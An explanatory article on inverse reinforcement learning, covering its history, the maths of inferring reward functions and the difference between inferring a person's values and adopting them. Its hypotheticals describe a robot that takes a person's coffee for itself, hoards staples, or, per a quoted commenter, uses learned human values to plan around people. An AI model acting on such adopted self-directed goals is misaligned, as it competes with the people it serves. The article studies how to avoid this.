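# Inverse reinforcement learning and human values: inferring what people want without adopting it

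## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and where did it come from?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine, and its reward function gives each situation or action a number for how much the agent values it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. IRL is called "inverse" because it works backwards from behaviour to reward. Economists and control engineers worked on versions of the problem decades before it had this name, and researchers who want AI systems to learn what humans value are now interested in it.

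Someone who watches a woman make coffee every morning for a month will probably conclude that she wants coffee. But if there is no tea in the house, making coffee isn't evidence that she prefers it to tea. If the coffee machine jams every other day and she keeps using it, she probably wants coffee quite badly. Or she may care mostly about the caffeine, or about ten minutes alone in the kitchen. Before inferring what she wants, the observer needs an account of what else she could have done and what would have happened if she had.

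### The problem forwards and backwards

The usual account is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a decision problem with five parts. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out as the common ground of the economic and the machine-learning work on the subject. In the kitchen the parts are these:

- The states are the situations she can be in: no drink yet, a cup of coffee in front of her, a cup of tea in front of her.
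- The actions are what she can do in a state: run the coffee machine, boil the kettle, go without, drink.
- The transition probabilities, p(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Her machine works on 95 mornings in 100.
- The reward function, r(s, a), gives the number she attaches to taking action a in state s.
- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its face value.

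"Markov" means that the probability of what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how she got there. A policy, π, is a rule that specifies what she does in each state, or the probability that she takes each action.

The forward problem goes from reward to behaviour. Given all five parts, find the policy that makes this expected sum as large as possible:

E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

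The mathematician Richard Bellman showed in the 1950s how to break the sum into single steps. The value of a state, V(s), is the best that any action offers when one adds its immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever it leads:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Suppose drinking coffee is worth 5 to her, drinking tea is worth 2, the effort of making either is worth −1, and γ is 0.9. The kettle never fails, but if the coffee machine fails, she leaves the house without a drink. Running the machine is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 5, or about 3.3. Boiling the kettle is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2, or 0.8, and going without is worth 0, so she makes coffee. If the machine wears out and works only one morning in ten, running it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5, or −0.55. She then switches to tea, even though her reward function hasn't changed.

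In the inverse problem, the observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and what she did, and lacks only the reward function. Suppose the machine still works well and she makes coffee every day, and the observer assumes that both drinks take equal effort and that she always picks the better option. Then 0.95 times the value of coffee to her exceeds the value of tea, so she values coffee at least about 5 per cent more than tea. Infinitely many pairs of values satisfy that inequality.

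The observer could conclude even this much only by assuming that she always picks the better option. An assumption about how a person's values produce their actions is a behavioural model, and AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that no one can infer a reward function from a policy without one.

### Copying the actions instead

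A simpler use of a month of observations is to learn the person's behaviour without inferring what they want. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) distinguishes between estimating a person's policy and inferring a reward function from it. To estimate the policy, the observer calculates the share of visits to each state on which the person took each action. With enough visits to every state, these shares approach the true probabilities. Behavioural cloning only estimates the policy. It uses ordinary supervised learning, in which the program treats each pair of state and action as a labelled example and learns to predict the action from the state.

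An advantage of cloning, as Rawat and Rust note, is that it needs no assumption that the actions were good ones. A cloner can't be wrong about why the woman makes coffee, because it doesn't infer a reason. But its predictions can fail when the kitchen changes. In its records, she goes to the coffee machine every morning that she hasn't had a drink, so on the day the machine wears out, the cloner predicts that she will keep pressing the button. A version of this problem appeared early on with ALVINN, a neural network that learned in the late 1980s to steer a van from human driving. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contained almost nothing about how to get back there.

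Someone who knows her reward function can redo the calculation with the new transition probability and predict that she will choose tea. The inequality above is not enough for this prediction, because a woman who valued coffee more than ten times as much as tea might keep trying a machine that works one day in ten. Cao and colleagues argue more generally that a reward function that fits the behaviour is enough to imitate it in the same surroundings, but predicting behaviour in other surroundings may require the person's actual rewards.

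A 2018 experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust describe, shows the difference between imitating a demonstrator and inferring its reward function. The researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A policy trained to imitate the demonstrator failed completely. A second agent, which had a reward function recovered from demonstrations, used it to practise in the altered body and learned to crawl. The comparison is a little uneven because only the second agent could practise, but an imitator has no goal of its own to practise towards.

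### From shoppers and pilots to machines

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed the best-known early version of the idea that choices are evidence of preferences. He wanted a theory of the consumer that did not depend on measuring satisfaction. In his theory, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. If she is consistent, she will not then buy the second when she can afford the first. Economists call this revealed preference. The theory deals with purchases one at a time and does not account for uncertain outcomes, such as whether a coffee machine will work.

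Engineers reached the same question through control theory. A control law is a rule that turns the measured state of a system, such as an aircraft, into a steering signal. In the vocabulary above, it is a policy. A performance index is a formula that scores how well the system runs, usually as a cost. Engineers normally choose the index and derive the control law from it. Kalman (1964) reversed this problem in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* by starting with a control law and seeking all the performance indices for which it is optimal. He solved the problem exactly for a narrow class of linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control. Control theorists have called the general problem inverse optimal control ever since.

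A year later, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965) applied Kalman's question to human beings. Obermayer and Muckler, who worked at the Bunker-Ramo Corporation under contract to NASA, complained that engineers could compute the optimal control law for any performance index but could rarely say what they meant by good performance. Many tried one index after another until the result looked right. Researchers had also often remarked that a trained pilot behaves as if optimising something, so Obermayer and Muckler asked which performance criteria, if any, make a human operator's behaviour optimal.

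One of the earlier studies they review shows why the question was worth asking. In 1960, Leonard compared mathematical models of human operators with the settings that would have minimized their average squared tracking error. The humans came close, except when controlling the ailerons of a simulated F-80 jet, which control its roll. The pilot turned out to be deliberately keeping loose control of the ailerons so he could concentrate on pitch. He may have been flying well by his own criterion, even though he did poorly by the one the analyst had chosen.

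Obermayer and Muckler also saw that asking which cost function a control system optimises is uninformative unless the allowed cost functions are restricted, because any system, even an unstable one, is optimal if the cost function is odd enough. They followed Kalman's restrictions, computed indices for several published models of human operators, and called their data inconclusive. Some of the models did not fit the theory at all, though a few trends were consistent with the hypothesis that operators optimise.

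Economists, too, moved from single purchases to decisions that unfold over time. Cao and colleagues trace this work to Thomas Sargent, who in 1978 studied a dynamic version of the problem using firms' demand for labour. In the 1980s, John Rust formulated the problem as a Markov decision process, as he and Rawat describe in their survey. An optimal policy normally picks one action per state, but real people in what looks like the same state do different things. Rust explained this by supposing that the person sees something the observer does not. The woman who makes tea one Tuesday, for example, may have a sore throat. Her choice is still the best one for her, but the observer has to describe it with probabilities because he doesn't know about the sore throat.

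Economists call this approach structural estimation, and they wanted it because of the same problem that makes the cloner fail in the kitchen. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when the government changes its policies, so a summary of past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new law. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that economists can learn almost nothing from past data about what a lower tax would do. A 2022 study estimated what Danish drivers want from cars and used the result to simulate tax rates the country had never tried.

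Machine learning took up the problem in 1998, when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper in the proceedings of a learning theory conference. Rawat and Rust write that the economic and machine-learning work had "independent origins". That seems fair for the methods, but the question itself was probably less independent, since Russell's short bibliography includes Sargent's paper on labour demand and a paper by Rust, along with studies of horse gaits and bee foraging.

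Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell gave what became the standard definition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They defined IRL as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They also described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, found it uncomfortably large, and offered three algorithms for choosing from it.

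### Two reasons to want the reward

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for inverse reinforcement learning. One was to find out what a natural agent, such as a foraging bee or a human, is optimising. The other was apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert's demonstrations.

The second use drove most of the early engineering, because for many tasks no one can write down the reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of driving, where a driver trades off several things at once and would struggle to put exact weights on them. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) illustrates the difficulty with the task of deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. With IRL, the expert drives, a program infers the weights, and ordinary reinforcement learning then finds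 a policy that scores well under those weights. Ng and Russell argued for inferring the reward because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. To learn how travellers weigh distance against traffic, hills, safety and scenery, its researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The fitted function's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

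The first use later attracted people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people want. They face the driving problem on a far larger scale: nobody has managed to write human values down as a reward function, though records of human behaviour are plentiful. AIhub suggests that IRL, in its most general form, could let a system learn a representation of human preferences from raw observations of what people do. Here humans are the natural agents whose rewards researchers want to learn, as a biologist might want to learn a bee's.

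Such a study produces a belief about someone else, and forming that belief is value inference. Apprenticeship learning then makes the inferred reward function the machine's own goal, which is value adoption. This step is natural for a robot learning to drive, but odd for a robot that has learned only that a woman wants her coffee.

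## Why should a robot that learns a person wants coffee not want coffee itself?

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in the simplest way to use IRL for alignment, in which a robot watches what people do, infers their reward function and then acts on it. The first flaw, which the paper calls obvious, is that the robot would adopt the human reward function as its own. People's behaviour, especially in the morning, often shows a desire for coffee, and a robot can learn this with IRL, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" The paper describes this flaw as "easily fixed". The designer gives the robot the fixed objective of "optimizing reward for the human", and the robot gets better at this as it learns the human's reward function. Most of the paper addresses the second flaw, that IRL assumes the person just does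 the task and never stops to teach.

A robot that wanted coffee would mostly be a nuisance. But people also go to great lengths to earn money, gain influence and stay alive, and a robot that adopted those wants would compete with the people it learned them from.

The coffee example is slightly older than the warning in the 2016 paper. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Stuart Russell, who co-wrote that paper, imagined a domestic robot that sees its owner crawl out of bed and grind "brown round things" in a noisy machine. He said the robot should learn that having coffee is part of what humans value in the morning. He also said that a domestic robot has to "share" a good cross-section of human values, because otherwise it might cook the cat when the fridge is empty and the children are hungry. To avoid that, the robot needs to know how much the family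 cares about the cat compared with dinner, but it doesn't need to be hungry or fond of cats itself.

Other writers have used the word just as loosely. Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, describes value alignment as teaching robots so that "what's important to us will also be important to them". This could mean a robot that brings people coffee or one that takes their coffee for itself. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, is more careful, saying that the robot should discover how important coffee is, "not to itself, of course", but to the human.

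### Inferring, adopting and assisting

When a waiter hears a customer order steak and forms a belief about what she wants, he is doing value inference. If he brings her the steak, he is assisting her by choosing actions that satisfy her reward function, as far as he knows it. If her order makes him want a steak for himself and he eats hers, he has adopted her value.

A robot can infer what a person wants without wanting it too or wanting to help the person get it. A good poker player works out what her opponents want so that she can take their money. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil* expects that a sufficiently intelligent AI with bad goals would learn human values too, and would use that knowledge to plan around them.

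Adopting a person's goal and helping the person achieve it are harder to tell apart in mathematical terms. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose as their solution, the human and the robot both receive exactly the human's reward, so one could fairly object that the robot has adopted the human's reward function after all. The answer, in the sense of adoption that matters here, depends on whether the robot's function still rewards the person getting coffee or now rewards the robot getting it.

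### One cup, Alice and a robot

Suppose a robot has watched Alice for a month. She is always alone, there is enough coffee for one cup, and she makes it and drinks it. Let f(s, i) equal 1 if agent i has coffee in state s, and 0 otherwise. Two reward functions could explain her behaviour:

- The actor rule: whoever acts has coffee. The reward is f(s, i), where i is the agent who is acting.
- The Alice rule: Alice has coffee. The reward is f(s, Alice), no matter who is acting.

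In every observation the agent who acts is Alice, so i = Alice and the two functions give the same number to everything she could have done. Any behavioural model will then assign her actions the same probability under both. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two after the robot has seen the data:

P(actor rule | data) / P(Alice rule | data) = [ P(data | actor rule) / P(data | Alice rule) ] × [ P(actor rule) / P(Alice rule) ]

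The first bracket on the right equals 1, so the odds never change. If the robot initially assigns the two rules equal probability, it will still do so no matter how many breakfasts it observes.

One morning there is a cup of coffee on the counter, Alice is sitting at the table, and it is the robot's turn to act. The two rules now give different rewards:

| What the robot does | Reward under the actor rule | Reward under the Alice rule |
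|---|---|---|
| Keeps the cup | 1 | 0 |
| Hands the cup to Alice | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves the cup on the counter | 0 | 0 |

A robot that plans with the actor rule keeps the cup, even though it can't drink coffee. If it plans with the Alice rule, it hands the cup over. If it is undecided and averages the two rules, keeping the cup and handing it over are each worth 0.5, so it has no reason to prefer either.

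### Bob moves in

More data may not be the answer. Suppose Bob moves in and fetches coffee for himself every morning but never for Alice, even when she is standing there with an empty cup.

If everyone in the house valued Alice's coffee, Bob would bring her the cup. Suppose the robot's behavioural model assumes that a person takes the better action nine times in ten. Bob would then keep the cup nine times in ten if he valued his own coffee, but only one time in ten if he valued Alice's. Each morning that he keeps it multiplies the odds by nine in favour of the actor rule, under which each person values their own coffee. If the odds start even, they reach 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, after five such mornings. The robot can then be almost certain that Alice values Alice's coffee and Bob values Bob's. If Carol comes to stay, it can predict that she will fetch a cup for herself.

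But if the robot uses the best-supported rule as its own objective, it is now almost certain that it should keep the cup. Learning more about people has made its plan worse, because the evidence supports the claim that each person in the house values their own coffee, and the robot has applied that claim to itself as if it were one of those people.

The robot could instead maximise f(s, Alice), or f(s, Bob), or the sum of the two. All of these objectives are compatible with its observations, because those only show what Alice and Bob pursue. Watching them for longer won't reveal whose reward the robot ought to maximise, so its designer has to choose.

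Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this choice when they set up their game with one human player, whose reward the robot also receives. They mention a robot that serves a group of people with competing objectives only as an interesting extension. That case needs more thought even in the one-cup kitchen, where f(s, Alice) + f(s, Bob) equals 1 whichever of them gets the coffee. A robot that maximises this sum has no reason to give the coffee to one rather than the other.

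### What "I" refers to

If Alice and Bob both say "I want coffee", they want the same thing in one sense and different things in another. If there is only one cup, they can't both have what they want. Philosophers have studied this mostly through the word "I", which is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it and when or where.

The standard example comes from John Perry's *The problem of the essential indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each circuit, and finally Perry realised that he himself was the shopper. Sider, in *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, asks what changed in Perry's beliefs at that moment, since he had known all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Something must have changed, because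 he stopped following the trail. Perry argues that descriptions can't replace some indexicals, and that these indexicals have a special connection to action.

Perry's example is about belief, but the philosopher David Lewis extended the idea to desire in the same year. On Lewis's account, someone who wants coffee in the ordinary way wants to have a certain property, that of being a person with coffee, rather than wanting the world to be a certain way. Representing such a desire requires a possible world with an individual marked in it, which philosophers now call a centred world. The function f(s, i) has this form, where s is the world and i is the marked individual. A robot that learns this function from Alice can adopt her desire by setting i to itself, which gives f(s, robot), or assist her by keeping i set to Alice, which gives f(s, Alice).

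Not everyone accepts that indexicals are special. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2013 that the whole topic is an illusion. Perry (2022) maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that some indexicals are essential, at least in the sense he intended, and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* describes his reply to Cappelen and Dever as "devastating". The robot's designer can stay out of this dispute, because the functions f(s, robot) and f(s, Alice) send the cup to different places whether or not "I" has any special role in thought.

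The supermarket story does show that a robot needs beliefs about itself, even if its reward function never refers to it. Perry wanted the mess to stop, a goal that wasn't particularly about him, but he couldn't act on it until he knew which shopper he was. Similarly, a robot that wants Alice to have coffee has to know that the gripper holding the cup is its own.

Ethicists draw a related distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral values. A value is agent-relative if a full statement of it must refer to the person who holds it, and agent-neutral otherwise. Alice's desire for her own coffee is agent-relative, while her wish that malaria should disappear is agent-neutral. Agent-relative values needn't be selfish. A father's desire that his own children eat well is agent-relative, and a robot that adopted it would want its own children to eat well, rather than his. The coffee problem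 doesn't arise with agent-neutral values. If a robot adopts Alice's wish about malaria, it wants exactly what she wants, so adopting her wish is equivalent to helping her achieve it.

Immanuel Kant gave an example of two people sharing an agent-relative want. Francis I of France supposedly said that he wished for whatever his brother Charles, the Emperor Charles V, wished for, and both wanted Milan. Kant used the example to show that the pursuit of private happiness can't serve as a law for everyone, but it also applies to the robot and the coffee. Francis adopted Charles's want by wanting Milan for himself, whereas assisting Charles would have meant giving him the city. A robot that adopted a person's want for coffee in the same way would want the coffee for itself, rather than wanting the person to have it.

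### Do people catch goals from each other?

Psychologists have studied whether people who infer someone's goal also adopt it. Aarts, Gollwitzer and Hassin (2004) proposed in *Goal Contagion* that people automatically take on goals they see others pursue. In the first of their six studies, 83 Dutch undergraduates read a five-sentence story about Johan, who is planning a holiday with friends. Before the holiday, he works on a farm in one version and volunteers in his community in the other. Neither version mentions earning money, but in a pilot test, 18 of 20 readers of the farm version named it as his goal, compared with 1 of 19 readers of the volunteering version.

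The students then saw a message saying they could earn money in a final task if enough time was left. The researchers timed how quickly the students dismissed the message and clicked through the task before the paid one. Clicking boxes is nothing like farm work, so a difference in speed could not come from copying Johan's actions. The farm story had an effect, but Corcoran, Brohmer and colleagues (2020) note in *When your goals inspire my goals* that it appeared only among students who needed money. Aarts and colleagues also found that people did not adopt a goal when the other person pursued it in an unacceptable way.

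Corcoran and colleagues tried to separate inferring a goal from adopting it. In three preregistered experiments with 840 students in total, participants read about a student who was planning either to take a job or to do an internship. In one experiment with 160 participants, 83.8 per cent of those who read about the job said that she was trying to earn money, compared with 8.8 per cent of those who read about the internship. In a pilot version that mentioned a coming holiday, only 36 per cent had seen money as the aim. The story made no difference to how hard participants then worked to earn money themselves, so they had inferred the goal without adopting it.

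Goal contagion is a small effect, if it exists. *Do behavioral observations make people catch the goal?* (Brohmer, Eckerstorfer and colleagues, 2021) combined 48 effects from 4,751 participants and found an average of 0.30 standard deviations. One correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results halved this to 0.15, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.02 to 0.32. The meta-analysis and the failed experiments come from the same group in Graz, so they aren't fully independent. *The effect of psychological distance on automatic goal contagion* (Wessler and Hansen, 2017), from the University of Salzburg, found more contagion in one of two preregistered studies when participants felt closer to the person they had read about.

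If contagion does happen, it may be because an observer automatically infers someone else's goal and then mistakes it for their own, a suggestion by the psychologist Kristin Laurin that Brohmer and colleagues describe. In the notation above, the observer would mistakenly replace f(s, Johan) with f(s, me).

Psychologists also have trouble distinguishing a person's own goals from goals they attribute to someone else. A common test checks how quickly people recognise words such as "money" after reading the story. Corcoran and colleagues point out that the test can't separate the two, since thinking about either kind of goal makes the word come to mind faster. A month of watching Alice alone has the same limitation.

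These experiments offer some evidence that an observer can infer a goal without adopting it, but they can't show how a robot will behave. The students already had uses for money, and the contagion that did occur seems to have depended on that, whereas a robot has no interest in coffee unless someone gives it one.

### When the robot should take the demonstrator's place

Sometimes a robot should adopt the goal it infers. Suppose Alice teaches a car to drive by driving it herself. Her behaviour fits two goals, "keep the car you are driving on the road" and "keep Alice's car on the road". The engineers want the car to learn the first. If it learned the second, it would look after Alice's car, but would have no reason to stay on the road itself when driving without her.

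In apprenticeship learning, the aim of most early work on IRL, the apprentice is always supposed to step into the master's place and take on the master's reward function. Kasenberg notes that the two can pursue the same goal even if the master has legs and the apprentice has wheels. Self-reference in the reward function therefore does no harm.

So learning a task differs from learning a person's wants, even when the recordings are the same. A robot that learns a task takes the demonstrator's place, but to learn what she wants, it has to keep treating those wants as hers.

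Suppose a robot learns to make coffee for Alice from recordings of her making her own. In every recording, she stops the milk from boiling over, keeps her hand away from the steam, and drinks the coffee. The robot should adopt her concern for the milk. It should probably also protect its gripper as she protects her hand, since a melted gripper can't make coffee. But the coffee must still go to Alice. Her care for her hand and her desire for coffee both refer to herself, and her movements don't show that the robot should adopt its own version of the first but not the second.

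Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem in an example where a robot learns to make office supplies by watching a human make two items. The robot can make up to 90 items of one kind, and it has to work out whether the human prefers paperclips or staples. The state records how many of each the human owns, so the robot makes supplies for the human. If the state had instead recorded how many the maker owns, the same demonstration could have produced a robot that accumulates staples for itself.

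### Is the flaw easily fixed?

In the cooperative game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define, the human and the robot receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the human's action, aᴿ is the robot's action, and θ stands for what the human wants. Because the formula represents the human and the robot separately, the robot can't misread "the human gets coffee" as "whoever acts gets coffee." It gains nothing by keeping a cup that the human wants. A designer who can write the objective down can make this distinction about as easily as replacing a variable for whoever acts with the name Alice.

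The paper compares the robot with an employee, who brings their own desires to the job. It argues that an artificial agent is different because its misalignment comes entirely from not knowing what the human wants, since people could program in the right reward function if they could specify it. This is reasonable for a planning program whose objective is a line of code. It is less obviously true of a language model, which picks up human goals from text and has no such line to edit.

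A designer who can write the objective still has to decide what part the robot should play. For a month, Alice made her own coffee. The Alice rule specifies that she should get the coffee, but not whether she minds who makes it. If she goes to the kitchen to have ten minutes alone, a robot that meets her at the bedroom door with a full cup has given her coffee but taken away the time alone she wanted. A crossword is a clearer case, since few people stuck on the last clue want someone else to write in the answer.

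The formula can express such wants, because R can depend on whose action filled the cup or the grid. But recordings of Alice alone never show the robot acting, so they can't show what R is when it does. To find out, the robot would have to ask her, or bring her a cup and see how she reacts. The game allows for this because both players act in it, but the robot then needs much more than a fixed objective and a month of video.

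The repair can also fail earlier, if the program's description of the kitchen leaves out who has the coffee. Suppose Alice records her mornings with a camera on her head, and the program learns a reward function from the pictures alone. Whenever she has coffee, there is a cup in the middle of the frame. The robot's own camera will show much the same picture when the robot is holding the cup, so a reward function defined on such pictures is already the actor rule. When Alice holds the cup, the robot's camera shows a woman with a cup, a view that never appeared in her recordings. The program can represent the Alice rule only if the designer gives it a description of the kitchen whose state includes Alice and who has the coffee.

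## How does a program work back from behaviour to a reward function?

If the program's description of the kitchen includes Alice and who has the coffee, the program can represent the right reward function, but it still has to infer that function from a month of records. The usual approach is to take a candidate reward function, work out what Alice would have done if it were hers, and compare that with what she did. The main methods differ in how strict this comparison is and in how they choose among the candidates that pass.

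### Kalman's steering rule

In one dimension, Kalman's problem is small enough to solve by hand. Take a shopping trolley with a bad wheel, and let x be its distance from the middle of the aisle. The further off it is, the faster it drifts, at a rate of a times x. The shopper pushes with force u, so x changes at the rate

x′ = ax + u

Her control law is u = −kx, which means she pushes back in proportion to the drift. The observer assumes she is minimising a running cost, qx² + u², added up over time. The first term penalises being off centre and the second penalises effort, so q measures how much she minds the drift compared with the effort.

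If she steers optimally, the cost still to come from position x has the form px². As she pays the running cost, the cost still to come falls at the same rate, so the two rates add up to zero. Any worse push would make the sum positive:

0 = minᵤ [ qx² + u² + 2px(ax + u) ]

The bracket is smallest when u = −px, so k equals p. Substituting this and dividing by x² gives

q = k² − 2ak

With a = 1 and k = 3, q is 3. With k = 1.5, the trolley still returns to the middle because her push outweighs the drift, but q is −0.75. A negative q means that the shopper likes being off centre, so no non-negative cost of this form makes that law optimal. When a is 1, q is negative for any k below 2. A shopper who minds the drift at all, and steers optimally, brings the trolley back faster than it would have drifted away.

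Some behaviour fits no reward function of the kind the observer allows. When the behaviour does fit, the answer here is exact only because the observer fixed the form of the cost in advance and left one number unknown. If the observer allows more forms of cost, several costs can lead to the same control law. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, worked out the conditions under which two cost criteria do so.

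### Which rewards make her actions optimal?

Ng and Russell solved the corresponding problem for Markov decision processes in which the reward depends only on the state. Suppose Alice can be in the bedroom (state 1) or the kitchen (state 2), and in either room she can stay or switch. She goes from the bedroom to the kitchen and stays there. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards of the two rooms, and V₁ and V₂ the long-run values of being in them if she carries on like this:

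V₁ = r₁ + γV₂

V₂ = r₂ + γV₂

In both rooms, her action takes her to the kitchen next, and the alternative would take her to the bedroom. Her behaviour is therefore optimal exactly when V₂ is at least V₁. Subtracting one line from the other gives V₂ − V₁ = r₂ − r₁, so the observer learns only that r₂ is at least r₁. She may love the kitchen, or dislike it slightly less than the bedroom, or not care where she is.

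For any number of states, write the transition probabilities as matrices, with a row for each state and a column for each state that might come next. Pₐ₁ is the matrix for the demonstrator's own action in each state, and Pₐ is the matrix for some alternative. If R is the list of rewards, the long-run values under her policy are (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Her policy is optimal if and only if, for every alternative a,

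(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every row. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this from Bellman's equation. The current state's reward is the same whatever she does in it, so it cancels, and only the value of where she goes next matters. In the two-room case, both rows reduce to r₂ − r₁ ≥ 0.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition. To get a more useful answer, Ng and Russell added two preferences. They wanted the demonstrator's action to beat the next-best action by as much as possible, summed over the states, and they wanted the rewards to be small and mostly zero. The program maximises

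Σₛ (margin in state s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and a cap on the size of any reward. The number λ sets how heavily large rewards count against a candidate. Everything in the problem is linear or easily made so, and standard linear programming software solves it quickly.

In Alice's case the sum is 2(r₂ − r₁) − λ(|r₁| + |r₂|). With a cap of 1 and λ = 1, the program gives the kitchen a reward of 1 and the bedroom a reward of −1. With λ = 3, it gives both rooms 0. Her behaviour is the same in both calculations, so the analyst's choice of λ alone determines whether she appears to dislike the bedroom or to have no preference. Ng and Russell presented their preferences among reward functions as heuristics. These are reasonable, but they describe the program rather than Alice. The next section discusses how much behaviour can show without them.

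The method also assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally. If Alice makes coffee on twenty-nine mornings and tea on one, in what looks like the same state, both drinks must be optimal, which leaves only reward functions under which the two options have exactly the same value. Later margin methods relax this assumption. In the version that Dong (2026) describes in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, the demonstrator's action should beat each alternative by one unit, but the program can break this rule in a given state and incur a penalty. The one morning of tea then adds a small penalty instead of ruling out a preference for coffee.

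### Doing as well as the demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng assumed that, for a task such as driving, the designer can at least list the features that matter, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has hit something. Each state s has a list of feature values φ(s), and the reward is a weighted sum, w·φ(s), whose weights w the observer doesn't know. They also assumed that the demonstrator tries to maximise this reward, though she may not succeed.

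The method depends on a quantity called the feature expectations of a policy:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

A policy's feature expectations, written μ(π), are how much of each feature the policy π accumulates on average, with later amounts discounted. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, then the policy's value is w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good whatever the weights are. An apprentice program that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore does as well as she does by her own standards, even if it never recovers her weights.

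Abbeel and Ng look for a match in four steps:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a small number ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

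At the end, the designer tries out the collected policies and picks one, or the program mixes them at random in proportions that bring the average within ε of the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always ends. With k features, it takes a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to k. They also proved that, to end up within ε of the demonstrator with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to record

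m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. That is a cautious figure. They tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks of which a few carried rewards, with γ at 0.99. To come within a tenth of the highest conceivable score with 95 per cent confidence, the formula asks for about 100,000 demonstrations. In practice the apprentice approached the demonstrator's performance after a few. A program that copied the demonstrator's action in squares where it had seen her, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more.

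Their better-known test used a driving simulator. The car travels at 56 miles an hour on a three-lane highway, faster than all the other traffic, and the driver can only choose a lane or leave the road on either side. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions above all, and the "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible. Using 15 features and 30 rounds per style, the program produced a policy that visibly imitated each one. The nasty demonstrator was in collision 11.7 per cent of the time, and the policy learned from that style 13.3 per cent. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one. This is value adoption in the sense used here, because the program learned to pursue what the demonstrator seemed to favour, whether that was crashing or driving in the right-hand lane.

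The weights are less reliable than the driving. In another style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The program imitated her successfully with weights of +0.81 for the middle lane, −0.51 for the right lane and about −0.02 for the verge beyond it. Taken literally, these weights mean she would much rather drive on the grass than in the right lane, but the recordings contain no evidence of this because she never left the middle. Abbeel and Ng are clear that they guarantee only how well the program performs, not that it recovers the true reward. That may be enough for a self-driving car, but it is a serious gap for someone who wants to know what a person values.

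Abbeel and Ng later worked with radio-controlled helicopters. Learning from a demonstrator is useful here because a program that began by exploring at random would almost certainly crash on its first flight, as The Gradient points out. In work published in 2007 with Adam Coates and Morgan Quigley, they had a human pilot fly the helicopter and used the flights to help find a model of its dynamics and a reward function. Their controller then completed four aerobatic manoeuvres on a real helicopter: a flip, a roll, and two kinds of funnel, in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle.

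An apprentice that only matches a poor demonstrator will be poor too. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire addressed this by assuming that the designer can define every feature so that more of it is never worse. Their apprentice looks for the policy that makes its smallest improvement over the demonstrator on any feature as large as possible. The true reward is a weighted average of the features, so the overall improvement is at least that large. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, reduced the search to one linear programme, which ran up to a hundred times faster in their experiments. The apprentice can outperform the demonstrator, but only because the designer has specified the direction in which each feature affects the reward.

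### Odds on what she wants

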